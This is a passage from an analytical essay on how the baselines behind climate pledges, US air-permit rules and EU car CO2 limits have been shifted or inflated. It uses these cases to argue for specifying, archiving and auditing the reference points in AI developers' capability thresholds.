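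The argument would be more convincing if it also applied to abnormal years that help the party making the commitment. Russia's 2015 pledge, for example, was to emit 25% to 30% less than in 1990. La Rovere and colleagues point out that the country's emissions peaked that year, before the recession that followed the end of the Soviet Union. Much of the cut had therefore already happened for reasons unrelated to climate policy. If air traffic had boomed in 2020 instead of collapsing, the baseline would have risen, and airlines would have had little reason to ask for a correction.

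The change also probably undermined the pilot phase, which was meant to get airlines used to buying offsets. International emissions stayed below their 2019 level for all three years of the phase, so airlines had nothing to offset. Under the original formula, they would very likely have owed something by 2023, when most traffic had returned. Supporters of the change could reply that the industry had just suffered enormous losses and that its emissions were still lower than anyone had forecast.

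Whether ICAO weakened the commitment depends on what the airlines had committed to. If they had committed to the formula, both changes weakened the commitment, because 100 and 85 are well above 70. If they had committed to offsetting growth beyond the level expected for 2020, the first change roughly preserved the commitment and the second made it stricter, because 85 is well below 102. Brazil's government had faced the same choice between keeping a formula and keeping the amount of emissions it was expected to allow. In 2020, both chose the less demanding option. Brazil kept the formula and let the amount rise, while ICAO changed the formula to stop the amount from falling.

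## Pollution rules in which companies shape their own baseline

Brazil and Mexico loosened their climate pledges by raising the reference level after publication. A company can benefit in the same way without any revision if a rule lets it choose its own baseline or supply the data used to set it. US air-pollution rules let many factories choose their baselines, and EU rules let carmakers supply the data behind theirs.

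### Any two years out of ten

Under the US New Source Review programme, a company needs a permit before it changes a large industrial plant if the change would significantly increase the plant's emissions. A plant that needs a permit must install the best available pollution controls. Where the air fails health standards, the controls are stricter, and the company must also secure emission cuts elsewhere. Companies therefore have good reason to keep the calculated increase small.

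The Clean Air Act does not explain how to calculate an increase in emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) historically compared a plant's expected emissions with its average over the two years just before the change. A plant could use other years only if the permitting authority agreed that they better represented normal operation. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2002) let the owners of most plants other than power plants choose any 24 consecutive months in the previous ten years, without having to show that those months were representative.

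In a hypothetical case, a plant needs a permit for any change that raises its emissions by 40 tons a year or more, and the owner expects the plant to emit 520 tons a year after the change.

| Baseline (hypothetical) | Tons a year | Increase | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two years | 440 | 80 | needed |
| Average of the last ten years | 460 | 60 | needed |
| Highest two years of the last ten | 500 | 20 | not needed |

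The plant and the project are the same in each row. Any baseline above 480 tons lets the owner avoid the permit, so one period of strong business eight years ago is enough to avoid it. If the plant then emits 520 tons for two years, the owner can use 520 as the baseline for later projects over the following decade.

The rule limits this choice in several ways. An owner cannot count pollution that the law has since prohibited. If the plant burned oil with 2% sulfur in the chosen years and the law now allows at most 0.5%, the owner must cut the baseline for sulfur dioxide by 75%, from 500 tons to 125. The same applies to enforceable limits that the owner accepted voluntarily. All the existing equipment in a project must share one baseline period, and the owner needs adequate records for that period. In 2002 many plants had accurate records for only three to five years, so at first few owners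 could choose from the full ten years.

Owners could use a different period for each pollutant. A baseline might combine sulfur dioxide emissions from one boom with nitrogen oxide emissions from another, a mixture the plant never emitted in any two-year period. EPA (2003) refused to reconsider either this option or the use of the ten-year high. After reconsidering other parts of the rule, EPA made only two clarifications, neither of which affected the use of the ten-year high.

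Power plant owners had a shorter window and could use any 24 consecutive months in the previous five years, or another period if the authority agreed it was more representative. EPA reasoned that electricity demand varies with the weather and the economy, but that five years was enough to capture the variation.

### The argument from business cycles

EPA gave business cycles as its main reason for the ten-year window. If a factory applies for a permit during a slump, its emissions over the previous two years will be lower than normal, so a return to ordinary production looks like an increase. Supporters of the rule also argued that a recent baseline in effect confiscated plants' unused capacity.

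A study that EPA commissioned in 1997 found that business cycles differed greatly between nine industries, and could vary in length and intensity even within one industry. EPA nevertheless concluded that ten years was a reasonable period to capture a whole cycle. The study used output data for 1982 to 1994, long enough for only one full ten-year cycle, so it is weak evidence for ten years rather than, say, seven.

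Objectors wanted a window of two or five years. One warned that a plant could raise production to its ten-year maximum and that state and local regulators would be unable to address the extra pollution.

Business cycles are a good reason to look at ten years of data, but a much weaker reason to let the owner pick the highest two years, because the level most representative of a cycle is near its average. EPA originally proposed a 12-month baseline and extended it to 24 months so that short peaks would count for less. The longer period lowers the peak somewhat, but the owner can still choose the peak as the baseline.

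The best defence of a peak baseline is that it is compared with another peak. Owners had to project the plant's highest annual emissions in the five years after the change, or ten years if the change increased its capacity. Comparing that future peak with a past average would show an increase at any plant whose emissions vary with the business cycle, even if the project had no effect on them. Comparing two peaks avoids this problem, although a search of the past ten years will tend to find a higher peak than a projection of the next five.

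But EPA also let owners subtract from the projection any emissions that the plant could already have produced in the baseline period and that were unrelated to the project, such as those from growing demand. If 45 of the 520 tons in the example came from such growth, the owner would count only 475. That is 35 tons above the most recent baseline of 440, so the project would need no permit even without a favourable choice of years. The exclusion and the choice of baseline years therefore protected a plant recovering from a slump against the same problem.

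EPA's argument about certainty is more convincing. Owners and authorities had disagreed over which years were representative, and a fixed window made that dispute unnecessary. It also removed the incentive to run a plant hard before applying, which owners have when they know the last two years will be the baseline. But a formula that leaves the owner no choice, such as comparing a ten-year average with a projected average, would also provide certainty.

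EPA kept the older baseline for estimating a plant's effect on local air quality and for calculating the emission cuts it must secure elsewhere. That baseline was the plant's emissions over the last two years, unless the authority agreed to other years. The agency evidently regarded recent years as the better guide to what a plant actually emits. But an owner who avoided review by choosing a high baseline never had to make those calculations under the programme.

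EPA expected fewer projects to need permits under the new rules. It did not expect air quality to suffer, because it thought the old rules had discouraged owners from making their plants more efficient. This reasoning is plausible for a project that reduces emissions per unit of output, but less so for one that lets a plant run for more hours.

Fourteen states, the District of Columbia, and several cities and local air districts challenged the rule in court (State of New York, *Brief of Government Petitioners*, 2005). In June 2005 a federal appeals court upheld the ten-year window, the five-year window and the exclusion for unrelated growth in demand, finding them permissible interpretations of the Act and not arbitrary, according to the court's own summary on FindLaw. The court ruled only on what the law allowed EPA to do and did not decide whether the highest two years make a good baseline.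 It sent other parts of the rule back to the agency, including a separate test for plants with modern pollution controls, according to ELR's *New York v. EPA* (2005).

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research also uses a peak as its baseline, the fastest extended period without much help from AI. This also reduces false alarms, but Anthropic judges which periods qualify, much as a factory owner chooses which two years to use.

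### Why carmakers gained from high test results

A factory owner chooses a baseline from past emissions, but European carmakers had a chance to influence theirs while the data were still being collected.

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. Until 2017 it measured them with a laboratory test designed in the 1970s, and by then emissions on the road were almost 40% above the official figures. It then phased in a more realistic test, known as WLTP, which generally gives higher results for the same car. During the changeover, new cars received a figure from each test. The 2020 limit of 95 grams per kilometre still applied to the figures from the old test.

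The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed in 2017 that new cars should emit 15% less in 2025 than in 2021, and 30% less in 2030. The proposal gave no limits in grams. In the law as adopted, the 2021 baseline is not what cars emitted that year but the old limit converted to the new test. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, set out the conversion, which in simplified form is

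B = 95 × W/N.

N is a maker's 2020 average on the old test, and W is its 2020 average on the new one. The baseline B for the whole market is the average across makers, weighted by how many cars each registered in 2021.

High emissions figures normally hurt a carmaker because they count towards its limit, but in 2020 only N counted. W affected only the limits for later years, so a maker could report a high W without breaching the current limit. Makers benefited from a low N and a high W because both raise the ratio. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* (2018), by the German research institute Oeko-Institut, says the Commission had "unintentionally created a huge incentive" to aim for a high W, and cites the institute's October 2017 paper discussing the problem.

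Makers could easily raise W by declaring figures higher than those measured in the laboratory, because a car's official figure is the one its maker declares. The declared figure must be at least 1% above the measured one if the maker runs a single test, and may equal it if the maker runs three, but there is no upper limit. Makers also have a legitimate reason to declare a higher figure, because cars from the production line must later pass checks against it.

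In July 2018 the Commission's scientists reported that declared values were on average 4.5% above measured ones, and as much as 13% in some cases, according to Bloomberg's *Carmakers Give European Union New Emissions-Testing Headache* (2018). They also found signs that carmakers were inflating the measured values. Auto Express, citing the Financial Times, described tests in which cars started with depleted batteries, so that the engine burned extra fuel to charge them. Carmakers had also reportedly switched off the system that stops the engine when a car is stationary, and driven in gears that raised emissions. The manufacturers denied any trickery, according to Müller's *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018).

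### How inflation reduces a 15% cut

If a maker's cars really emit 100 grams per kilometre, a 15% cut brings the limit to 85. If the maker declares 104.5 grams, the limit becomes 88.8 (85% of 104.5), and the real cut is only 11.2%. An inflation of 4.5% therefore removes about a quarter of the required cut. In general, when a maker inflates its baseline by a fraction i, a target of r requires a real cut of

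1 − (1 − r)(1 + i).

*Documents reveal*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, gives an example that includes the manipulated measurements. The maker's test setup adds 5% to a true value of 100 grams, and the declaration adds another 4.5%, for a total of about 110 grams.

| Baseline for a true value of 100 | Real cut under a 15% target | Real cut under a 30% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no inflation) | 15% | 30% |
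| 104.5 (declaration only) | 11.2% | 26.9% |
| 109.7 (test set-up and declaration) | 6.7% | 23.2% |

The 15% target loses more than the 30% target in each case, both in percentage points and as a share of the promised cut. Companies therefore gain most from inflating a baseline when they have promised a small improvement.

These figures assume that makers stop inflating their declared values once the baseline is set. If a maker still declared 4.5% too much in 2025, the real cut would be the full 15%. Brazil's pledge would likewise have kept its strength if the new inventory method had raised every year's estimate equally. Makers gain by exaggerating during the baseline period and then reporting accurately, so part of an apparent improvement after that period can be a change in reporting.

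### The switch to measured values

Two European commissioners responded in July 2018 by proposing to calculate future limits from measured values instead of declared ones. *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) adopted that approach for the limits from 2025. Carmakers had to send the Commission a measured value for almost every car they registered in 2020, although some with special targets were exempt.

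Suarez and colleagues at the Commission's research centre used these data to calculate the baseline. After filling gaps and removing faulty entries, they had usable figures for 11.4 million cars, or 97.6% of those they needed. Declared values for non-electric cars were on average 4.8% higher than measured values.

| | With measured values (the law) | With declared values (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
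| New test compared with old test | 1.157x | 1.211x |
| Baseline | 110.1 g/km | 115 g/km |
| Limit for 2025 (15% cut) | 93.6 g/km | 98 g/km |
| Limit for 2030 (55% cut) | 49.5 g/km | 52 g/km |

The right-hand column uses the declared ratio to estimate what the limits would otherwise have been. The 2030 limit reflects a 55% cut because the EU tightened that target in 2023. The change of method made the 2025 limit more than 4 grams stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1623* (2023) gave the new values legal effect.

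The change kept declared values out of the 2025 baseline, but makers still declared high ones. The average gap was 4.5% in the early data of 2018 and 4.8% across the cars of 2020. One likely reason is that the limits for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values. As a result, those limits averaged roughly 115 grams instead of 110, which benefited makers for four years.

The interim limits also gave each maker a stronger incentive to declare high values than the 2025 baseline did. A maker's limit for 2021 to 2024 depended on its own ratio, or that of the group it complied with, so it kept the whole benefit of declaring high values. The 2025 baseline was a market average. Volkswagen's group had about a quarter of the registrations in that average, so inflating its figures by 4.5% would have raised the common baseline by only about 1.1%, and its competitors would have shared the benefit. Transport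 & Environment wanted the Commission to investigate whether makers had colluded. Under the interim limits they didn't need to, because each gained from declaring high values whatever the others did.

The need for a safety margin does not fully explain the gap either. On average, Hyundai and Kia declared values less than 2% above their measurements, while Seat and Mazda's European company declared values more than 6% above theirs. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, recommended lowering a maker's limit if it had intentionally inflated the ratio of declared to measured values (ICCT's summary of its findings). A regulator would find intent hard to prove from the size of the gap alone, because some makers may have less consistent production and need a wider margin.

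Outsiders could not see the gap between measured and declared CO2 values while manufacturers were producing the baseline data. ICCT's *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values* noted that the public databases did not distinguish between the two.

It is less clear whether the measured values were accurate. The official measurement includes a correction for electricity flowing into or out of the battery, which should cancel most of the benefit of starting with a depleted one. The other corrections that Suarez and colleagues list, for speed, distance and temperature, might not account for a disabled stop-start system or a poor choice of gears. Suarez and colleagues compared declared values with measured ones, which would not have revealed that a maker had set up a car to burn more fuel in the test. If such set-ups had still added 5% to measured emissions in 2020, the baseline without them would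 have been about 105 grams, and the 2025 limit would have been about 89 grams instead of 93.6.

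## Writing a threshold whose reference is hard to move

The EU changed how it sets carmakers' baselines only after critics pointed out that carmakers could gain by reporting high emissions. AI developers can specify how a threshold's baseline is set when they write the threshold, before anyone knows which choices will favour which model. A detailed specification can't stop a company from changing its baseline later, but it makes it much harder to change it unnoticed.

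### What the text has to specify

Some companies already specify parts of a threshold well. Jackson and colleagues reproduce one from the AI programming company Magic. A model crosses it if a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies the attacker's skill, time and money, but not what "substantial" means. Amazon also describes the attacker, but compares its model with "other publicly available research or tools" without giving a date.

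*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. Only Google DeepMind had specified a counterfactual, a world "without generative AI". OpenAI had specified none for either of its two cyber levels, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

The list below draws on Koessler and colleagues, who ask for a clearly defined baseline, period and territory, and on Anterola and colleagues, who ask for fixed test conditions. The other entries are inferences from the earlier cases, in which someone moved a reference that the original commitment had not fixed.

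| Element | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Actor | Skill, training, money and time |
| Comparison | The tools the control group may use, including AI models by name and date |
| Tasks | The version of the task set and the weight of each task |
| Test conditions | Harness, computing budget and number of attempts |
| Human population | Whom researchers recruit, how they pay them and how they count failures |
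| Measure | A difference in percentage points or a ratio |
| Level | The number, and the harm it stands for |
| Scope | The period and territory in which harm counts |
| Uncertainty | The sample size, and which end of the confidence interval decides |
| Changes | Who may revise any of these, on what grounds and with how much notice |

Even a less obvious entry, such as the time period, can decide a result. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit companies' yearly planning, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside the threshold.

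Test conditions affect whether a model crosses the lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. To cross it, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model released before 2026 had done so, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. The researchers fix the harness and limit each attempt to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models succeed more often when allowed more tokens, so a model that always fails within this limit might succeed with a higher one.

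They also want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance and to count the threshold as met when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. With the Clopper–Pearson interval they use, a single success is enough, however many attempts fail, so the number of attempts matters more than the interval. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would cross the threshold in 40% of tests with ten attempts and 92% of tests with fifty.

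The last entry in the list is about who has power over the threshold. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, had 166 experts rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and least that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). They also tended to disagree that governments alone should set them (−0.42). A company that can revise a threshold on its own has almost as much power as one that sets it alone, so the same objection seems to apply to revisions.

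### Two baselines and a limit on the total

Readers can miss how much risk has built up if a developer uses only a rolling baseline, or how little a new model adds if it uses only a fixed one. The developer can avoid both problems by reporting both figures. In the hypothetical laboratory task, it would publish the 20-point increase over old tools and the 5-point increase over today's.

The policy also has to specify which figure triggers the safeguards, or the developer could pick the convenient one after the test. The fixed figure is the better trigger because a rival's release can't lower it. The rolling figure can help the developer choose between safeguards, for example by showing whether attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere. Using both figures this way requires another control group and means applying some safeguards to models that add little to what is already available.

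A fixed baseline also catches small increases that add up, as long as attackers simply use the most capable model. It doesn't catch harm that grows because more people attempt attacks, or because many AI systems each cause accidents. Only a limit on total harm would cover those. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm per success. They add up the differences between harm with and without AI, then adjust the sum for how widely the developer offers the model.

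The researchers estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion in extra harm a year. To keep that figure below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. The researchers stress that many of the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions and that they left out AI's benefits to defenders. A limit on total harm therefore covers more than a limit on uplift, but is much harder to apply.

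It also rewards low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to ask different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to adjust an estimate to produce a low total.

### Keeping old data and linking new tests

A fixed baseline is usable only if someone keeps the evidence behind it. For an uplift trial, that evidence is the control group's work and results, the participants' backgrounds, the tools they had, the tasks and the marking guide. Researchers could then compare a new group with the archived one without recreating the internet of an earlier year, and could mark the old work again if they found a mistake in the guide.

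An archive of weapons-related tasks is dangerous if it leaks, and a leak would also let developers train models on the tasks. Comparing a new group with an archived control group also loses the benefit of random assignment, because the people in the two groups may differ. Any chance error in the archived result also affects every later comparison. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, five of the 76 people without language models finished, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%. A threshold of double the true rate could then be anywhere from 4% to 30%. A control group that will be used for years should therefore be much larger than one for a single trial.

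Developers will still have to replace task sets, much as statistical agencies have to update the basket of goods behind a price index. The agencies price the old and new baskets in the same period and use the ratio to join the two series, so that the change of basket doesn't look like a change in prices. AI evaluators can do the same by running the same models on both task sets before they switch.

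METR's time horizons for GPT-5 (138 minutes on the original suite, 214 on the new one) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289 and 320) show how this could work for a threshold. Interpolating linearly between the two models, a threshold of four hours on the original suite corresponds to about 4 hours 45 minutes on the new one. Keeping the threshold at four hours on the new suite would have made it stricter.

The models used for the link have to be close to the threshold. The horizon of the first GPT-4 fell by 35%, and applying that change to the four-hour threshold would have cut it to about 2 hours 35 minutes. If no model is close yet, the developer should keep the old test running until one is. Linking preserves only how strict a threshold is, so if errors in the old tasks had made the original level too high, the new level would be too high as well.

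### Restating the level when the data change

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which many companies use to count their emissions, has rules for revising old data. A company must choose a base year for which it has verifiable data and explain why it chose that year, according to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025). It must also write a policy for recalculating that year's emissions, give the basis for any recalculation, and state any "significance threshold", the size of change that triggers one. Climate Leaders, a US Environmental Protection Agency programme with similar rules, described the aim as comparing "like with like".

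A company recalculates its baseline after buying or selling a business, for instance, but not because its own output has grown. Similarly, an AI threshold's baseline would be recalculated if researchers found that they had mismeasured what novices could do in 2021, but not if better tools let novices do more. Recalculating for better tools would turn the fixed baseline into a rolling one.

As Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions* explains, a company must apply its policy to increases and decreases alike, so it can't accept only the corrections that help it. It may also have to add up small changes. California's climate registry, for example, set the trigger at a cumulative 10% of base-year emissions, so four increases of 3% would each stay below it but together compound to 12.6%.

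The Protocol's main weakness as a model is that it leaves companies to decide what counts as significant. GHG Protocol (2025) polled a working group in May 2025 and found that most members wanted to require a significance threshold, but they were split on whether it had to be a number. The group's later agenda included what companies should do when they lack the data to recalculate (GHG Protocol, 2025), a problem that an archive would largely prevent. GHG Protocol (2026) was still discussing both issues in August 2026. The 2004 edition remains the latest, according to GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026), and Trellis expects a public consultation on its replacement in the second quarter of 2027.

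Recalculating the baseline can also weaken a threshold if the percentage or multiple applied to it stays the same, as Brazil's target showed. Suppose an AI developer has promised to act when a model doubles novices' success rate, and the archived control group's rate is 10%. If correcting the marking raises that rate to 15%, the developer can wait until novices with a model reach 30% instead of 20%.

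As with the climate pledge, nothing needs to change if the correction raises both groups' success rates by the same proportion. If it affects only the control group, the developer has to lower the multiple to about 1.3 to keep the limit at 20%. Researchers should therefore mark both groups' work again before anyone restates the level.

### What measured harm can anchor

A threshold is easier to defend if its level corresponds to a known amount of harm. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) tries to supply a baseline for cybercrime. It reviews 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. For example, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, while NIST, the US standards agency, gives a high estimate of $770 billion for US industries alone. A 20% increase would be about $3 billion on the first baseline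 and $154 billion on the second.

Lukosiute and colleagues made their own estimate from surveys of victims and figures on security spending. They put individuals' losses at about $200 billion a year, businesses' losses and response costs at another $200 billion, and additional spending on defence at $100 billion. The total is $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, and has not gone through formal peer review.

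The table shows how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add a given amount of damage. The middle column gives the researchers' figures, and the outer columns show the results of the same arithmetic at the ends of their interval.

| Added damage a year | If the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
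| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The central estimate depends heavily on what share of all cybercrime the survey of individuals covered. The survey asked about six kinds of crime, so the researchers had to divide the losses by the share that these six represent. They list that share as 14% in their table of inputs but use 30% in the formula. They argue that 30% is about right if one counts crimes, but concede that counting money lost may be more correct. Using 14% instead would raise the formula's result from about $207 billion to about $444 billion, and the total from about $500 billion to about $740 billion.

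The baseline also mixes periods. The survey of individuals dates from 2020, but the business figures come from a 2024 survey, when criminals already had language models. Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion as a "no-AI" baseline, but that description is only roughly right. They treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and note that it is a yearly total, whereas the $1 billion limit in California's law applies to a single incident.

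Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could use such incomplete data to detect a gradual AI-driven increase. They propose tracking a representative set of attacks, weighted by the damage each kind causes, and looking for signs of AI use, such as AI-generated code in malware. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from a category of crime by, say, 20%.

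The estimate therefore helps in choosing a threshold's level, but evaluators need a test to find out whether a model has crossed it. The estimate shows that a limit of $1 billion would allow almost no increase in cybercrime, while a limit of $100 billion would allow a large one. Anterola and colleagues separate these two tasks in their lowest cyber threshold, which they would keep even if the dollar figures changed. They found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

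### A vague threshold rewritten

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that "significantly increases beginners' ability to carry out cyberattacks". A full version of this threshold might read as follows. All the numbers are invented, except the estimate of cybercrime damages.

> We will apply stronger safeguards to any model that raises beginners' success rate by 10 percentage points or more over that of our January 2026 control group. Beginners are adults with a computing degree but no experience in security. Each gets 40 hours, $500 and one simulated attack from version 1 of our task set. Three in four get a long task, which took the median security professional over four hours, and the rest get a short one. We pay a fixed fee plus a bonus for success, and count people who give up as failures. The control group had 400 people, who used the internet with AI features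 blocked. Each new group has 400 people, recruited in the same way, who use the model without refusals and with the best publicly available harness. The threshold is met unless the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the difference is below 10 points. Ten points represent $10 billion a year in added cybercrime damages worldwide, assuming each point adds 0.2% to damages of $500 billion. If that estimate changes by a cumulative 10% or more, we will keep the $10 billion and restate the points. We will also report the difference from a new control group that has today's AI tools, but it will not affect the decision. Any other change to the threshold needs an independent panel's consent and 90 days' notice, and we will report results under both the old and new wording.

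In the first tests, 12% of the control group succeed, compared with 26% of people using model A and 16% of people using model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase over the control group | 14 points | 4 points |
| Upper end of the 90% interval | 18 points | 8 points |
| Threshold | met | not met |

If the lower end of the interval had to exceed 10 points, even A would not need the safeguards, because its lower end is about 9.5. Developers would then benefit from running small trials, whose intervals are wide. The rule in the text uses the upper end, so a small trial counts against the developer. With only 100 people in each group, B's upper end would be about 12 points, and B would need the safeguards too. This protects the public but causes some false alarms.

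A competitor releases a model with which 24% of beginners succeed. Model A adds only 2 points compared with that model, and its developer has to publish this figure. But Model A is still 14 points above the fixed control group, so it keeps its safeguards. If the developer thinks the safeguards are no longer useful, it can ask the panel for a change, but it can't declare on its own that Model A no longer meets the threshold.

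The panel approves a revised set of harder tasks because the old ones rely on outdated software. Researchers test both models and a new control group without AI on the new tasks. Model A's increase is now 5 points, with the upper end of its range at 8, and model B's is 2 points. If the threshold level stayed at 10 points, A would lose its safeguards without having changed. On a straight line between the two models, 10 points on the old tasks correspond to about 4 on the new ones, so A still meets the threshold. But the upper end of B's range is about 5 points, so B would meet it too. To show that B is below the new level, the developer would need about 1,100 people in each group instead of 400, so linking to a harder test can be expensive.

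If better data lead researchers to raise their estimate of cybercrime damages from $500 billion to $750 billion, each point of uplift stands for $1.5 billion instead of $1 billion. On the original tasks, the level then falls from 10 points to about 6.7, and B, with an upper end of 8, needs the safeguards. Had the developer promised to limit the increase in damages to 2% instead of $10 billion, the level would have stayed at 10 points and the permitted damage would have risen to $15 billion. Either promise is defensible, but the developer has to state which one it is making.

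The data clause is the weakest part of the text. If the estimate fell to $250 billion, the level would rise to 20 points and A would lose its safeguards. Within the researchers' own interval for cybercrime damages, the level could be anywhere from 5 to 50 points. Refusing all downward revisions to the estimate would be one-sided and give companies a reason to resist better data. A reasonable compromise is to use the same formula in both directions but let a looser level take effect only after the panel reviews the new estimate.

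### When a fixed reference goes stale

The main objection to a fixed reference is that it becomes outdated. By 2030, few attackers will resemble a control group that worked without AI in 2026, and every leading model may be far above the threshold. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) almost as much as they wanted them to be verifiable.

If every model crosses a threshold, the developer can add a higher one and keep the old one in force. Anterola and colleagues propose a series of cyber thresholds of this kind, from helping with an attack to breaking into well-defended systems without human help.

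With a fixed baseline, researchers can also mistake the effects of other changes for effects of AI. They could check for this every few years by testing a small new group without AI. If 17% of its members succeeded instead of 12%, about 5 of model A's 14 points would come from something else, such as better ordinary software. This check becomes less reliable as it gets harder to find people who have learned nothing from AI.

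Developers can also set a date for reviewing each threshold. The old version should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because letting it expire first would reward whoever delayed the review.

The objection is strongest for details that describe what attackers can afford. If computing gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to pay for over 100 million tokens per attempt, and a test capped at that number will increasingly understate what a model lets them do. A budget set in dollars would buy more tokens each year and keep the test realistic. But results from different years would then be harder to compare, so evaluators would also have to run the test with the old token limit.

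## Checking whether a reference has been changed

A company can change a threshold's reference without editing its policy. The policy's wording is usually public, but the control groups, task sets and marking guides behind it often are not. To find out whether a model would have crossed the threshold under the old reference, an auditor has to examine all of these and redo the comparison.

### How an auditor would proceed

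1. List every reference that the threshold depends on, such as the baseline's date, the control group's tools, the weights of the tasks, the test conditions and the data behind the threshold's level. For each, record which version applied to the last decision and which applies to this one.
2. Compare the versions themselves, not the company's summaries of them.
3. Recompute the latest result under the old references.
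4. Classify each change as a correction, a neutral update or a weakening.
5. Find out who approved each change and whether they already had a result for the model.

The first step is quick if the company specified all these elements when it wrote the threshold. Otherwise the auditor has to reconstruct them from test reports and interviews. For the second step, a company can publish a digital fingerprint of each test file when it adopts the test. An auditor can then confirm that the tasks have not changed, even if they are too dangerous to publish.

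The third step sometimes requires running the new model on the old test, but if only the marking or the weights have changed, recalculating from saved answers is enough. Testing only under the old conditions can underestimate a model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 with the older, minimal harness.

A change to a reference should be classified by its reason and its effect separately. A correction fixes an error under the original terms, and the company must apply it to every affected result. A neutral update leaves models near the threshold on the same side of it. A weakening lets a model stay below a threshold it would otherwise have crossed. A change can be both a correction and a weakening, as when Brazil adopted a better estimate of its 2005 emissions but kept its percentage cut.

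A company can also weaken a threshold for a defensible reason. In October 2024, Anthropic changed one of its thresholds, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically. Anthropic said that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not need the stronger safeguards. That may well be right, but an auditor should still record the change as a weakening, along with the reason.

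### Three changes and one missed threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises novices' success rate at least 15 percentage points above a control group's. Half of the tasks are basic and half are hard, and the control group has no AI. Before deciding whether a new model needs the safeguards, the developer corrects a marking guide that had rejected a valid method on some hard tasks, raises the share of basic tasks to 80%, and uses a new control group that has today's AI tools.

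With the corrected marking, the success rates are:

| Group (hypothetical) | Basic tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 70% | 44% |
| Control group without AI | 50% | 12% |
| Control group with AI | 60% | 22% |

Under the old marking guide, the rates on hard tasks were 40% with the model and 10% without AI. The developer kept everyone's answers, so the auditor can calculate the increase under different combinations of references.

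| Marking | Share of basic tasks | Control group | Increase | 15-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Without AI | 25 points | met |
| Corrected | 50% | Without AI | 26 points | met |
| Corrected | 80% | Without AI | 22.4 points | met |
| Corrected | 50% | With AI | 16 points | met |
| Corrected | 80% | With AI | 12.4 points | not met |

The developer reports the last row and adds no safeguards, although the model would have needed them under the old references. Correcting a real marking error slightly raised the figure, so the fair comparison is between 26 and 12.4 points.

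If the auditor starts from the old references and makes only one of the other two changes, the model still meets the threshold, so each change looks harmless. But if the auditor starts from the new references, reversing either change makes the model meet the threshold again, so each looks decisive. The auditor therefore has to calculate the result for each combination of changes. Three changes give eight combinations and ten give more than a thousand, so a developer that revises everything at once makes its decision much harder to check.

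If novices usually fail because of the hard steps, those steps are the better guide to the danger and the new task mix weakens the threshold, even if most laboratory work is basic, as the developer might argue. The developer might also say, correctly, that hardly any novice works without AI now. Comparison with the new control group is then useful for measuring what one more model adds, but this group succeeds 10 points more often than the old one on both kinds of task. To keep the threshold equally strict after that change alone, the developer would have had to lower the level from 15 points to 5.

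The auditor then looks at the dates. Suppose the developer tested an early version of the model on 3 March and found an increase of 24 points. Its staff proposed the changes on 20 March, and the board approved them on 2 April. The board followed the company's procedure, but the staff already knew that the model was likely to cross the threshold. The sensible remedy is to judge this model under the old references, with the marking corrected, and use the new ones from the next model onwards. If the board had approved the same changes in January, before anyone had tested the model, there would be less reason to suspect the developer's motives, but the changes would weaken the threshold just as much.

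### What model reports disclose

An auditor outside the company usually has to start from its model reports, also called system cards, in which developers publish their safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what these reports should contain. It has 28 criteria for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and several of them cover the references that an auditor needs:

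| Subject | What a report needs for full credit |
|---|---|
| Score ranges | Which scores would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability, and whether the developer set them before or after the test |
| Test format | Any departure from the method the test's designer recommends, and the reason |
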